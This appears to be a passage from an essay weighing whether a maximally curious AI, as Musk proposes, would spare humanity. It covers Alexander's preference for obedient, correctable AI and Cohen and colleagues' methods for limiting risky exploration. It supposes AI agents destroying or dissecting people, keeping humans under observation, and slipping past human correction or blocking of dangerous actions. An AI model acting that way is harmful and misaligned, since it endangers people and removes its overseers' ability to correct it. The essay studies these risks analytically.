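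Two of his other examples don't fit the 2013 agent. He suggests that a curious AI might replace people with random noise, which is more complex than they are. An agent that values surprise might do that, but KL-KSA gains nothing from noise. He also imagines an AI that wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system and destroys the solar system to make the answer simple. An agent that wanted perfect predictions might do that, but a knowledge-seeking agent would lose everything it could have learned from what it destroyed.

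These distinctions help only if developers can build the agent they have in mind, and Alexander doubts that they can. Training rewards curious behaviour, but many different goals would produce that behaviour in training. An AI that explored Mayan ruins and the moons of Neptune could have learned any of those goals.

A better case for Musk's view begins with how little an agent would lose by sparing people. The Earth has about three millionths of the mass of the solar system and receives about half a billionth of the Sun's light, so an agent could leave the planet and its sunlight alone and still build a telescope of almost the same size. Even a modest interest in people would then outweigh the loss. People also keep producing new languages, discoveries and institutions, which an agent could simulate reliably only if it already understood people very well. Extinction would permanently end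 that supply of information. If the agent wanted to know how free people live, it would also have to leave at least some of them free.

This is a reasonable argument that a knowledge-seeking agent might not exterminate humanity, at least while it still had much to learn about us. It doesn't show that people would live well. The agent might keep a small population under observation, or run painful experiments on some people and leave others alone. The argument also depends on the agent realising how much it could still learn from people before it did anything irreversible.

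The forum post *maximal curiousity is not useful* rejects Musk's plan as actively harmful. It argues that an AI could value truth either as a means to something else or for its own sake, as with a child who loves dinosaurs. An AI that valued truth as a means would treat people according to its other goal, so its curiosity would not protect them.

xAI has described its work in less radical terms, as building AI to accelerate human scientific discovery and advance "our collective understanding" of the universe. That could describe an ordinary research assistant. It leaves open whether curiosity would make the assistant safe.

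Alexander prefers an AI that follows orders. Its owner could order it to be maximally curious, then tell it to stop if it started dissecting people. If the AI were curious from the outset, the owner couldn't correct it this way. An obedient AI would also be useful for office work before it became very powerful, which would give its developers time to find and fix problems. This approach leaves a great deal of power with whoever gives the orders, but Alexander points out that Musk would also be choosing the AI's goal under his plan, and he couldn't change it later.

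### Limiting the experiments

A designer could let the agent choose its own questions but restrict how it investigates them. Cohen and colleagues review several ways to do this for reward-driven agents. An agent can practise in a simulator, as some driving systems do. It can ask for help in unfamiliar situations, or let a person block dangerous actions. It can also limit itself to actions that will probably let it return to where it started.

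Each method makes exploration safer by limiting what the agent can learn. A simulator contains only what its programmers put in, apart from consequences they didn't foresee, so an agent can't use it to discover an unknown law of nature. A person can block an action only if they recognise it as dangerous. Cohen and colleagues think that in complex environments a mentor might avoid some very dangerous sequences of actions merely because they are complicated and unfamiliar, even if the mentor couldn't recognise the danger. This is one reason they prefer to let the mentor explore.

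The rule about returning would keep the agent out of the shaft, but it wouldn't necessarily protect anyone else. An agent could dissect a person and then go back to where it had been standing. A designer could forbid all irreversible changes, but that would rule out dissolving a sample, drilling a core or testing a drug on a volunteer. So the designer has to specify which changes matter, and can do this only for consequences that somebody has thought of. The most informative experiments are often those whose consequences nobody can predict. For example, a chemist who heats a new compound for the first time may not know whether it will explode.
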